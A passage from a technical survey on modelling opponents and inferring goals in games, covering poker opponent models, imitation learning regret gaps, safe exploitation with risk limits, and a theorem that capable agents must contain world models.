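In the prisoner's dilemma example, patience has the opposite effect, because the punishment lasts forever. With a discount factor of 0.8, the observer would defect, since it would expect a payoff of 15.4 from defecting and 15 from cooperating. At 0.9, it would cooperate rather than risk the punishment.

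Testing is more attractive if the observer will play more matches against opponents who all use the same strategy. The discount factor can then stand for a 90% chance that a match continues for another round. Defecting in the first match lowers the observer's expected return by 1.6, but with probability 0.4 it reveals a way to earn an extra 20 in every later match.

### What knowing the opponent's payoffs adds

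An observer that knows its opponent's payoffs may be able to rule out some false beliefs without testing them. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) adds this knowledge to the definition of self-confirming equilibrium. Players assume that opponents will act in their own interest, at least until an opponent does something unexpected. A player can therefore dismiss a threat that an opponent would be worse off carrying out.

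This does not settle the prisoner's dilemma example, because a self-interested opponent could reasonably respond to the observer's defection in different ways, even with the same payoffs. It might take the defection for a slip and keep cooperating, for fear that defecting would end cooperation for good. It might also expect more defections and stop cooperating.

With three or more players, false beliefs can also sustain play that no Nash equilibrium allows. Dekel and colleagues discuss an example due to Fudenberg and Kreps, in which either of two players can hand a decision to a third, who does not know which of them did so. If neither hands it over, both get 1. Otherwise, the third player's decision gives 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. If each expects the third player to favour the other, neither hands over the decision, and they never find out what the third player would do.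 In a Nash equilibrium, the two would have to hold the same belief about the third player's strategy. Each would refrain from handing over the decision only if the third player favoured them at most a third of the time, but the third player must favour one of them at least half the time.

Levine and Fudenberg also gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must lead to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of their theorems and proves a corrected version with a stricter condition. The original conclusion still holds if players can always tell who deviated, as they can in two-player games where nobody forgets earlier moves.

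Even then, the players' models of each other may be wrong. Two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma might cooperate forever because they wrongly expect retaliation, but they would also cooperate forever in a Nash equilibrium where both cooperate until betrayed. Someone watching the game could not tell whether a player was right to fear retaliation.

### Cards that stay hidden

In games with hidden information, an observer may not fully see even the situations that play reaches. When a poker opponent folds, for example, the observer sees the fold but not the opponent's card. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) represents this with an *observability function*. For each way a hand can end, the function lists all the endings that look the same to the observer.

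His test case is Kuhn poker, which uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put in 1 and receive one card. The first player may bet another 1, and the second must then call or fold. If the first player checks instead, the second may bet. The players show their cards only if neither folds.

Suppose the observer bets 1,000 times with a king. The opponent calls 300 times with a queen and 50 times with a jack, and folds the other 650. The opponent must have held each card about 500 times, so it folded about 40% of its queens and 90% of its jacks. If the observer counted only the hands where it saw the opponent's card, it would conclude that the opponent never folds.

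Ganzfried calls a modelling method *consistent* if its model approaches the true strategy of any opponent with a fixed strategy, given unlimited rounds. If the method uses a random sample of candidate strategies, this must hold for every possible sample. When the observer sees everything, counting the opponent's actions at each decision is enough for consistency. Hidden information makes exact Bayesian calculation much harder, so researchers have relied on approximations.

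The most successful of these, Bayesian Best Response, draws a small number of candidate strategies from the prior before play begins. After each round it updates the candidates' probabilities and uses the weighted average of the candidates as its model. Ganzfried uses rock-paper-scissors to show that this model is not consistent. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and no candidate plays it more than 50% of the time, no average of the candidates can match the opponent's strategy.

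The method can fail even when some average of the candidates is exactly right. Suppose the opponent plays each action a third of the time, and the candidates are:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Relative likelihood after one of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of the three candidates matches the opponent. But Bayesian updating concentrates probability on the single candidate that fits best, because small differences in likelihood multiply from round to round. After 300 rounds with 100 of each action, the first candidate has a probability of about 99.8%. The best response to that candidate is to play scissors every time, which has an expected gain of 0.2 a round against it but an actual average gain of zero against the opponent.

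More candidates would help, but Ganzfried notes that the number needed may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

### How Ganzfried's algorithm attains consistency

Ganzfried's algorithm searches over all the opponent's strategies instead of a fixed sample. It describes a strategy by numbers y_r, one for each sequence r of the opponent's own actions. Each number is the probability that the opponent would play that sequence if the cards and the observer's moves allowed it. When the observer bets with a king and the opponent folds, the probability of that observation is

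½ · y(fold with a queen) + ½ · y(fold with a jack).

The algorithm chooses the y that maximises

Σ_r (α_r − 1) ln y_r + Σ_t ln( Σ_r q_r y_r ).

The first term represents the prior, whose parameters α_r must be at least 1. In the second term, the inner sum covers the sequences compatible with what the observer saw in round t, each weighted by the probability q_r of the cards involved. The expression is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and a standard gradient method can find it.

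Ganzfried proves that the estimates converge to the opponent's true strategy under two conditions. First, the observer must have a set of strategies such that, for any two strategies the opponent might have, at least one strategy in the set would lead to different observations against each. Second, the observer must keep using every strategy in this set in a share of rounds that does not shrink to zero.

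Playing a best response to the current model does not guarantee the second condition. If the observer stops betting with a king, it learns nothing more about how the opponent responds to that bet.

An observer can repeatedly reach every decision the opponent might face and still not learn the opponent's full strategy. Suppose the opponent either raises or folds, and the observer folds to every raise. The observer never sees the opponent's cards, so it learns how often the opponent raises but not which cards it raises with.

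In the experiment, Ganzfried's algorithm and Bayesian Best Response each played 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each of 100 randomly generated opponents. Bayesian Best Response used ten candidates. These were the average payoffs per hand at the end:

| Strategy | Payoff per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's algorithm | 0.573 |
| Bayesian Best Response | 0.557 |
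| The Nash equilibrium strategy that does best against each opponent | 0.173 |

Bayesian Best Response earned 97% of the highest possible payoff even though its model generally cannot converge to the truth. The high payoff of Ganzfried's algorithm is therefore only weak evidence that its model was accurate, and he does not report the model's error. In the experiment, his algorithm always played a best response to its current model, so it was not guaranteed to meet the conditions of his theorem.

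### When copying behaviour is not enough

An observer may want to take over the job of the agent it watches. Suppose a new navigation app learns from the records of an old one, which recommended routes to many drivers at once. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) ask in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* how to judge whether the new app has learned enough from the old one, which they call the *expert*.

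If every driver follows the recommendations, the natural measure is the *value gap*. Write σ for the new app's policy, σ_E for the expert's, and J_i for the expected return of driver i. The value gap is

max_i [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ],

the most that any driver loses when the new app replaces the old one.

Real drivers can ignore advice. The regret of an app, R(σ), is the most that any one driver could gain by departing from its recommendations while everyone else follows them. The *regret gap* is the new app's regret minus the old one's, R(σ) − R(σ_E). If it is zero, drivers have no more reason to ignore the new app than the old one.

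When there is only one driver, who can depart from the advice in any way, the regret gap equals the value gap. No other driver affects the return, so a driver who ignores the advice can get the best possible return, J*. The regrets are then J* − J(σ) and J* − J(σ_E), and their difference is the value gap.

With two players, the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is almost as large as possible. Tang and colleagues construct a game of H steps in which the expert and the learner recommend the same first moves, and play then follows a path with no rewards. If the first player disobeys, play reaches a state that never appears in the demonstrations. In that state, the expert would recommend a move to the second player that prevents any reward. The learner recommends a different move, which lets the first player disobey again and collect a reward of 1 at each of H − 2 later steps.

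In a game of 100 steps, the first player therefore gains nothing by disobeying the expert but gains 98 by disobeying the learner. Both players share the rewards in this example, so the disobedience harms nobody. In other games, a player could gain at the others' expense.

Even unlimited demonstrations would not solve the problem. For a driver who departs from the advice according to some rule φ, the possible gain splits into three parts:

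J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [ J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ) ] + [ J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E) ] + [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ].

The last bracket is the ordinary difference in value, which imitation can reduce to zero. The middle bracket is the expert's regret, which the learner cannot change. The first bracket compares how the two apps respond to the same disobedient driver. Demonstrations contain no information about this if nobody disobeyed the expert.

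### What coverage and queries can guarantee

To bound the regret gap, the learner needs to know what the expert would recommend after a deviation. Tang and colleagues consider two ways to learn this. The first assumes *β-coverage*, which means that the expert visits every state at least a fraction β of the time. In the second, the learner can ask the expert what it would recommend in any state, much as some observers in IRL can choose their own experiments.

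They also assume that no single action can change an agent's expected future return by more than u when the others follow the expert's recommendations. This excludes mistakes, such as a car crash, that would be too costly for even the expert to recover from. If ε is the error that training leaves, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

| Method | What it needs | Bound on the regret gap |
|---|---|---|
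| Copying the expert's recommendations, or matching its behaviour through IRL | β-coverage | εuH/β |
| MALICE | β-coverage | εuH |
| BLADES | An expert that answers queries | εuH |

Plain copying keeps the average error low, but the error can be as large as ε/β in a state the expert rarely visits, and a deviating driver may spend most of the time in such states. With 1,000 states, β is at most 0.001. If ε is 0.001, u is 5 and H is 100, the first bound is 500, even though regret cannot exceed 200 when rewards are between −1 and 1. The other two bounds are each 0.5.

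IRL lets the learner practise in the environment, which improves the guarantee on the value gap from order εH² to order εH. The guarantee on the regret gap does not improve in the same way, because by practising the learner finds out where a deviation leads but not what the expert would do there.

MALICE reweights the demonstrations so that each state counts as much as it would if a driver deviated in the most damaging way. BLADES sends the learner into the states that deviations lead to and asks the expert what it recommends in each. Tang and colleagues prove that all three bounds have the best possible order for their methods.

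The meaning of ε in the table differs by row. For copying, it is the average error in the states the expert visits. For the other two methods, it is the error under the worst deviation, which is harder to make small. If the demonstrations include a state only a few times, MALICE has little data on what to do there, however heavily it weights those examples.

Both algorithms also loop through every deviation they guard against. With ten states and three actions, one driver has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible deviations. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

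### Opponents that conceal their goals

Unlike an expert that answers queries to help the observer, an opponent has reasons to mislead. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies this case as a game between an attacker, who knows its own goal θ, and a defender, who knows only the possible goals and their prior probabilities. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Both players see every action but no rewards.

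The defender cannot update its beliefs about θ without knowing the attacker's strategy. In Bayesian IRL, the behavioural model gives the probability of each action under each goal, but an attacker that knows how the defender will interpret its actions can choose different ones.

The defender can still limit its losses by playing its equilibrium strategy. This holds the attacker's expected return to at most v, the *value* of the game, whatever the attacker does. The value is the attacker's expected return when both sides play as well as possible. The expected return is an average over the possible goals, weighted by the prior.

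To find this strategy, Zhang and colleagues use an auxiliary *dual game*. The defender keeps one number for each possible goal instead of a belief. Together, these numbers limit how much an attacker with each goal could still gain. The defender updates them after each attacker action and change of state, without needing to know the attacker's strategy.

### A thief and a guard

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thief who visits either a museum or a gallery on each of two nights, and a guard who chooses which one to protect. The thief gains θ from the museum or 1 − θ from the gallery, but only half as much if the guard is there. A guard who relies on records of earlier thefts estimates that θ is 1/3 and protects the gallery both times. However, the thief's goal has changed and θ is now 2/3, so the thief robs the museum twice and gains 4/3.

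In the alternative, the guard tosses a coin on the first night. The thief goes to the museum, the guard infers that the thief prefers the museum and protects it on the second night, and the thief gains 5/6 in total. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because the thief gains more by visiting the gallery first. It gains an average of 1/4 that night, the guard then protects the gallery, and the thief takes 2/3 from the unguarded museum, for a total of 11/12.

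The guard can do better by following the thief's first choice only most of the time. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. If the guard goes where the thief went last time with probability 7/8, a thief that prefers the museum expects the same total from either first choice:

- Museum first: 1/2 + 7/8 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 2/3 = 7/8
- Gallery first: 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 7/8 × 2/3 = 7/8

By symmetry, the same limit applies to a thief that prefers the gallery. The table shows the most a thief with θ = 2/3 can gain against different guards.

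| Guard's strategy | Thief's highest expected total |
|---|---|
| Rely on the old records | 1.33 |
| Toss a coin on both nights | 1 |
| Toss a coin, then always follow the thief's first choice | 0.92 |
| Toss a coin, then follow it with probability 7/8 | 0.875 |
| Know θ from the start | 0.67 |

In equilibrium, the thief hides its preference by choosing its first target at random. The guard learns nothing about θ before the second night but still limits the thief to 7/8 in total. On the first night, the thief gains an average of 3/8 by randomising, which is 1/8 less than the 1/2 it would have gained by going straight to its preferred target. On the last night, it has no reason to hide its preference because the guard can no longer use the information.

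Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on simulated computer networks, using an algorithm that approximates both players' equilibrium strategies. The attacker gained less against this defender than against one that inferred the attacker's goal from past attacks and treated that inference as certain. But the inferred goal generally differed from the real one, so the comparison favoured the new method.

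The guarantee requires that the true goal be on the defender's list and that the players have exactly opposite interests. If their interests conflict only partly, the strategy that limits the attacker's gain may not be the one that limits the defender's loss.

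## Acting on an opponent model that may be wrong

Ganzfried's algorithm converges to the opponent's true strategy only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. After any finite number of rounds, the observer has to act on a model that may be wrong. A more cautious response can limit the damage from the model's errors, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

Suppose the observer plays rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Its model assigns probability 0.5 to the opponent playing Rock and 0.25 each to Paper and Scissors. The best response is Paper, which scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round if the model is right. If the opponent instead plays Scissors every time, Paper loses 1 a round. Playing each action with probability 1/3 scores an average of zero, the value of the game, against every opponent.

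The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much less than the value of the game it earns against the worst possible opponent. It is 0 for the equal mix and 1 for Paper. One compromise is to play Paper with probability p in each round and the equal mix otherwise. This strategy has an exploitability of p and earns 0.25p a round if the model is right. An observer willing to risk 0.15 a round therefore gains only 0.0375.

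### The best strategy within a risk limit

The observer can do better for the same risk. A strategy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε, and an *ε-safe best response* is the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the model. McCracken and Bowling proposed this idea in 2004.

| Strategy | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
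| Coin toss with p = 0.15 | 0.283, 0.433, 0.283 | 0.0375 | 0.15 |
| 0.15-safe best response | 0.333, 0.483, 0.183 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| ⅓-safe best response | 0.333, 0.667, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always Paper | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The coin-toss strategy still plays Scissors 28% of the time, although Scissors is the worst action against an opponent that favours Rock. The 0.15-safe best response moves probability from Scissors to Paper and earns twice as much. It can lose 0.15 a round to an opponent that always plays Paper as well as to one that always plays Scissors, but both losses are within the limit. Accepting a third of the maximum risk yields two thirds of the possible gain, so keeping to a moderate limit gives up less of the gain than it might seem to.

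### Restricted Nash responses

Computing ε-safe best responses directly takes too much computation in large games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, instead use a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The observer cannot tell which is happening. The observer's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is a *restricted Nash response*. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Someone who expects a new version of a poker program to play 75% of its hands like the old one could set p to 0.75.

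Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response, where ε is the response's exploitability. The response is denoted σ, the model m, the value of the game v, and the observer's expected payoff u.

1. When the opponent is free, it does as much harm to σ as possible and holds the observer to v − ε. The observer's overall payoff in the modified game is therefore p·u(σ, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).
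2. Any other ε-safe strategy σ′ gets at least v − ε from the same free opponent, so its overall payoff is at least p·u(σ′, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).
3. Since σ is a best response in the modified game, its overall payoff is at least as high as that of σ′. The second terms cancel, which leaves u(σ, m) ≥ u(σ′, m).

The theorem does not guarantee that varying p will produce a response for every risk limit. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is the equal mix for any p below 2/3, the 1/3-safe best response for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and Paper above that. The 0.15-safe best response appears only at p = 2/3, where it ties with many others. In poker, the response changes in much smaller steps as p varies, so Johanson and colleagues could choose p to bring the exploitability close to a target.

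The method was tested on two-player limit Texas hold'em, using a simplified version of the game to compute strategies. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The average covers eight opponents, including A60, a weak program.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response, exploitability about 100 | 582 | 78 |
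| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 56 |

The best response lost to all seven of the other opponents. Best responses also won much less when the model was only slightly wrong. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm. A best response to S1239 won 106 against it, but a best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239. Restricted Nash responses to S1239 and S1399 won 111 and 105 against S1239.

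### Trusting the model where there are data

Using a single p assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere, but an observer may have seen thousands of an opponent's opening bets and none of its replies to an unusual raise. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that restricted Nash responses can perform badly for this reason. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses easier to exploit and less profitable against the real opponent. Records of the opponent playing against itself were useless because they left out so many situations, and the model's default in those situations was that the opponent would always call.

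A *data-biased response* uses a separate probability for each decision the opponent can face. One version sets it to

c(n) = c_max · n / (s + n),

where n is the number of times the observer has seen the opponent make that decision, and c_max and s are constants. With c_max = 1 and s = 1, the opponent has to follow the model half the time after one observation and 90% of the time after nine. Where the observer has no data, c is zero and the response allows for the worst the opponent could do. This version avoided the earlier failures, while one that gave the model full weight after a single observation did not. All these experiments let the observer see both players' cards after every hand, which real poker often does not.

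An observer has reason to limit its risk because its prior over opponents may be wrong. The opponent may also change its strategy during the match, or play timidly at first to set a trap. An observer that fully trusted its prior would not need a limit. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) shows that a strategy's expected payoff against a probability distribution over opponents equals its payoff against their average, so such an observer should play a best response to the average opponent, however uncertain it is.

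Johanson and Bowling formalise this by choosing the strategy that maximises expected payoff under the least favourable prior in a set. This strategy is a best response if the set contains a single prior, and an equilibrium strategy if it contains every prior. The formula for c(n), with c_max = 1, corresponds to an intermediate set of priors that treat each decision separately and carry no more weight than s observations of that decision.

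### Staking earlier winnings

An observer with a fixed limit of 0.15 could lose an average of 120 over 800 rounds. *Safe exploitation* is a stricter standard that requires the observer's expected total over the match to be at least the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) meets this standard by changing ε during the match, so that the observer risks only what it has already secured.

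In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent can also forfeit a round and lose 1, a forfeit puts the observer 1 ahead of the value of the game. The observer can then play one round of Paper, or six rounds of the 0.15-safe best response, and still expect at least to break even overall.

Winnings that come from luck do not count as secured. Suppose an observer plays the equal mix in the first round and then, if it wins, plays Paper in the second. Against an opponent that always plays Scissors, its expected payoff in the first round is zero, but a third of the time it wins that round and then loses 1 in the second, so its expected total is −1/3. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent, so an observer that starts with it never secures winnings it can safely risk, even against an opponent that always plays Rock.

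In large games, programs can compute only approximate equilibria. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, extend safe exploitation to observers that start from an approximate equilibrium. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the traditional standard is too strict when the observer's normal strategy is already exploitable.

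Outside two-player zero-sum games, even an exact equilibrium strategy can be risky. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each swerves with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1. Against a driver who never swerves, an observer playing this strategy expects −1.9, while one who always swerves gets −1. Ganzfried instead assumes that the other driver tries to do harm with some probability and acts rationally otherwise. Once that probability exceeds 0.1, the observer should always swerve. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, let the observer set its confidence in a prediction separately from the risk it will accept.

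### Certifying the strategy instead of the model

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a check on every strategy before the observer plays it. The main test is Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck and two betting rounds. The observer follows these steps.

1. It starts with an approximate equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 groups of similar situations.
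2. At six points in the match, it compares the frequency of each action with the equilibrium frequency. It counts a difference as real only if the whole confidence interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a cautious model by changing the equilibrium strategy by the smallest amount that these intervals allow.
4. It computes a restricted response to the model for some value of p.
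5. It searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply to this response, which gives the response's exploitability. It plays the response only if this is at most 0.15 chips a hand, and otherwise tries a lower p.

The figure from step 5 is the *certificate*. It is calculated without the opponent model, so it holds even if the model is completely wrong. It also covers an opponent that knows the observer's strategy and adapts to it. By contrast, the guarantee in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* holds only with high probability, because it relies on a set of possible strategies that probably contains the opponent's real one.

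Li and Huang tested the method against 24 fixed opponents, in ten 800-hand matches each. Half the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The table shows the average gain per hand over the equilibrium value, measured in the last fifth of each match. The *oracle* knows the opponent's exact strategy and plays a best response to it with no risk limit.

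| Strategy | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Oracle | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

The coin toss used the same model as the certified method and earned slightly more, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the limit. The response with a fixed p stayed within the limit, though the method did not guarantee this.

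Li and Huang also tried opponents that adapt. One computed a new best reply every time the observer changed strategy. That opponent's largest expected win was 0.063 a hand, which matched the certificate at that point. Without the limit, the observer lost an average of 1.79 a hand to it. Another opponent pretended to be weak and then exploited the observer's response. The observer lost 0.009 a hand to this opponent with the limit and 1.25 without it.

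The certificate limits only the expected loss per hand, so bad luck can make the actual loss larger. Small expected losses can also add up over a match, which safe exploitation prevents. The exact check requires a game small enough to search completely. It takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but Li and Huang leave full-sized poker to future work.

### What the gap to the oracle measures

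The certified method gained 18% as much as the oracle. The risk limit would reduce its gain even if its model were exact, so this figure does not measure the model's accuracy. Li and Huang computed restricted responses to the exact strategies of several opponents. A response could get 46% of the oracle's gain at 6% of its exploitability against an opponent that called far too often, but almost no gain was possible within the limit against one that deviated only mildly. When they doubled the limit to 0.30 for six of the opponents, the certified method's average gain rose from 0.160 to 0.234.

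The rest of the gap comes from having too few observations. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the observer needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations for each group of situations. In longer matches, with a slightly different statistical test, the method found something to exploit in more of the 12 opponents with small deviations: one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

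Large mistakes can also go undetected if they are rare. In a version of Leduc hold'em with ten cards, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to the oracle, but the situation where they blundered came up so rarely that the certified method confirmed nothing in 800 hands and gained nothing. Li and Huang do not report how much of the average gap comes from the limit and how much from missing evidence.

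### The same model error under two planners

In games too large to solve, the effect of a model error also depends on how the observer plans. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) studied this in Ground War, a simple strategy game in which two armies fight over points on a map. It compared two planners, each with 50 simulations per decision.

- *Rolling horizon evolution* starts with a plan of up to four actions, changes it at random and keeps the change if the simulated result improves.
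- *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible moves and spends more of its simulations on the moves that have done best so far.

Both planners used an opponent model to simulate the other army's moves. The real opponent attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by ten to one. Goodman and Lucas varied the ratio at which the simulated opponent attacked, from one to one up to ten to one, and compared the results with planning as if the opponent would never move.

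With rolling horizon evolution, the model helped only when its odds were nine or ten to one. At lower odds, the planner won more often by assuming the opponent would do nothing. With tree search, accuracy mattered less, and every version of the model was better than no model. Against a second opponent, which attacked at three to one, very inaccurate models made tree search only slightly worse.

A wrong model lowered tree search's win rate in a tournament with a wider range of opponents. Tree search won 53.4% of its games with no model and between 51.3% and 51.9% with a fixed model of one particular style. It did best, at 54.5%, when it also used tree search to choose the opponent's simulated moves. Rolling horizon evolution won 57.0% with no model and at most 53.9% with one.

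Goodman and Lucas suspected that rolling horizon evolution suffers more than tree search because it puts equal effort into all four actions in its plan, so it depends on predictions further into the future. Tree search concentrates on the next action. When they shortened the plans to a single action, moderately wrong models did about as well as no model, but performance still fell steeply as the error grew, so plan length explains only part of the difference.

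### How the losses combine

The observer's shortfall from an oracle has three parts:

- the gain that the risk limit rules out, even with a perfect model;
- the further loss from choosing the best permitted strategy for the model instead of for the real opponent;
- any further loss because the planner fails to find that strategy.

An inequality from Ganzfried and Sun limits the second part. Let M be the largest payoff in absolute size, and let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the modelled and true probabilities of the opponent's strategies. Any fixed strategy's expected payoff against the model is then within M·d of its expected payoff against the real opponent. As with errors in a reward estimate, the resulting loss can be up to twice this bound, so the second part is at most 2M·d. In poker, each of the opponent's strategies is a complete plan for every possible hand. Small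 errors at many decisions can therefore bring d close to its maximum of 2, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

The planner affects how much a model error lowers the observer's payoff, as Ground War shows, so the parts are not independent. But if the observer certifies its final strategy, neither the model nor the planner can lower the observer's expected payoff to more than ε below the value of the game.

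In rock-paper-scissors the planner is perfect, so only the limit and the model remain to consider. Suppose the observer again models the opponent as favouring Rock, but the opponent may actually play Scissors with probability 0.5 and Rock and Paper with probability 0.25 each. An oracle earns 0.25 a round against either opponent.

| Strategy | Shortfall if the model is right | Shortfall if the opponent favours Scissors |
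|---|---|---|
| Always Paper | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.15-safe best response to the model | 0.175 | 0.2875 |
| Equal mix | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the wrong model, 0.175 of the middle strategy's shortfall comes from the limit and 0.1125 from the model. Compared with always playing Paper, keeping to the limit lowers the observer's payoff by 0.175 a round if the model is right and raises it by 0.2125 a round if the opponent favours Scissors.

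## When good performance requires an accurate model

A single task tests only the parts of a model that affect the best action. In the guessing game, the observer's model only had to put the probability of Left above 0.5 under the first payoff rule and below 0.75 under the second. An observer that had to do well under both rules would need a probability between 0.5 and 0.75, and more rules with other thresholds could narrow the range. Doing well on enough different tasks can therefore require an accurate model.

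*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about models of an environment. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain the environment's transition probabilities, at least approximately, because anyone who can query the policy can estimate them.

### What the agent has to achieve

The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change. The agent can get from any state to any other.

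The agent receives a goal instead of a reward function, and its deterministic policy chooses an action based on that goal and the history so far. A goal consists of sub-goals, which are conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and a goal can include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

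The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, where δ is its *failure rate*. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or whether it plans.

### How choices between goals reveal a probability

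Suppose that pulling a lever in a certain room opens a door with probability p. A questioner who wants to know p picks two different first actions, a number of trials N and a threshold k, and then gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take the first action, then pull the lever N times and have the door open at most k times;
- take the second action, then pull the lever N times and have the door open more than k times.

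The agent can always return to the room, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens. Its first action commits it to either "more than k" or "at most k" openings. As k rises from 0 to N, an optimal agent switches from the first to the second when k reaches the median number of openings, which is within 1 of Np. Dividing the value of k at the switch by N gives an estimate of p.

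The table shows the choices around the switching point for p = 0.3 and N = 20.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Optimal agent's choice | Choice if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | More than k | More than k |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | More than k | Either |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | At most k | Either |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | At most k | At most k |

The optimal agent switches at 6, so the estimate is 6/20, or 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch at 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

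The questioner needs only the agent's first action for each goal and never has to watch it pull the lever. The questioner also doesn't have to try every k, because each question can halve the remaining range, as in Amin and Singh's experiments with gambles. Amin and Singh were trying to find the agent's goal in a known environment, while Richens and colleagues use known goals to find the environment.

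### How the error depends on failure rate and depth

Since N trials require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, the estimate p̂ satisfies

| p̂ − p | ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound is largest at p = 0.5:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

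Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it does so on very long goals. For an agent close to optimal, the model's error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001 and the depth is 101, the bound is 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, more than four times p. In 50 pulls, a door with this p most likely never opens, so an optimal agent chooses "at most k" for every k, just as it would if the door could never open. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited goal depth may not have to learn some rare transitions.

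The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. It still establishes more than the 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which is known for the claim that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem proves only that the best controller's policy is deterministic, which is also true of a policy that always takes the same action.

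An experiment tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With up to 50 repetitions per goal, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps to 0.034 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the method still worked because their average failure rate was low. However, the agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that is known to exist, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

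### Why agents with immediate goals reveal so little

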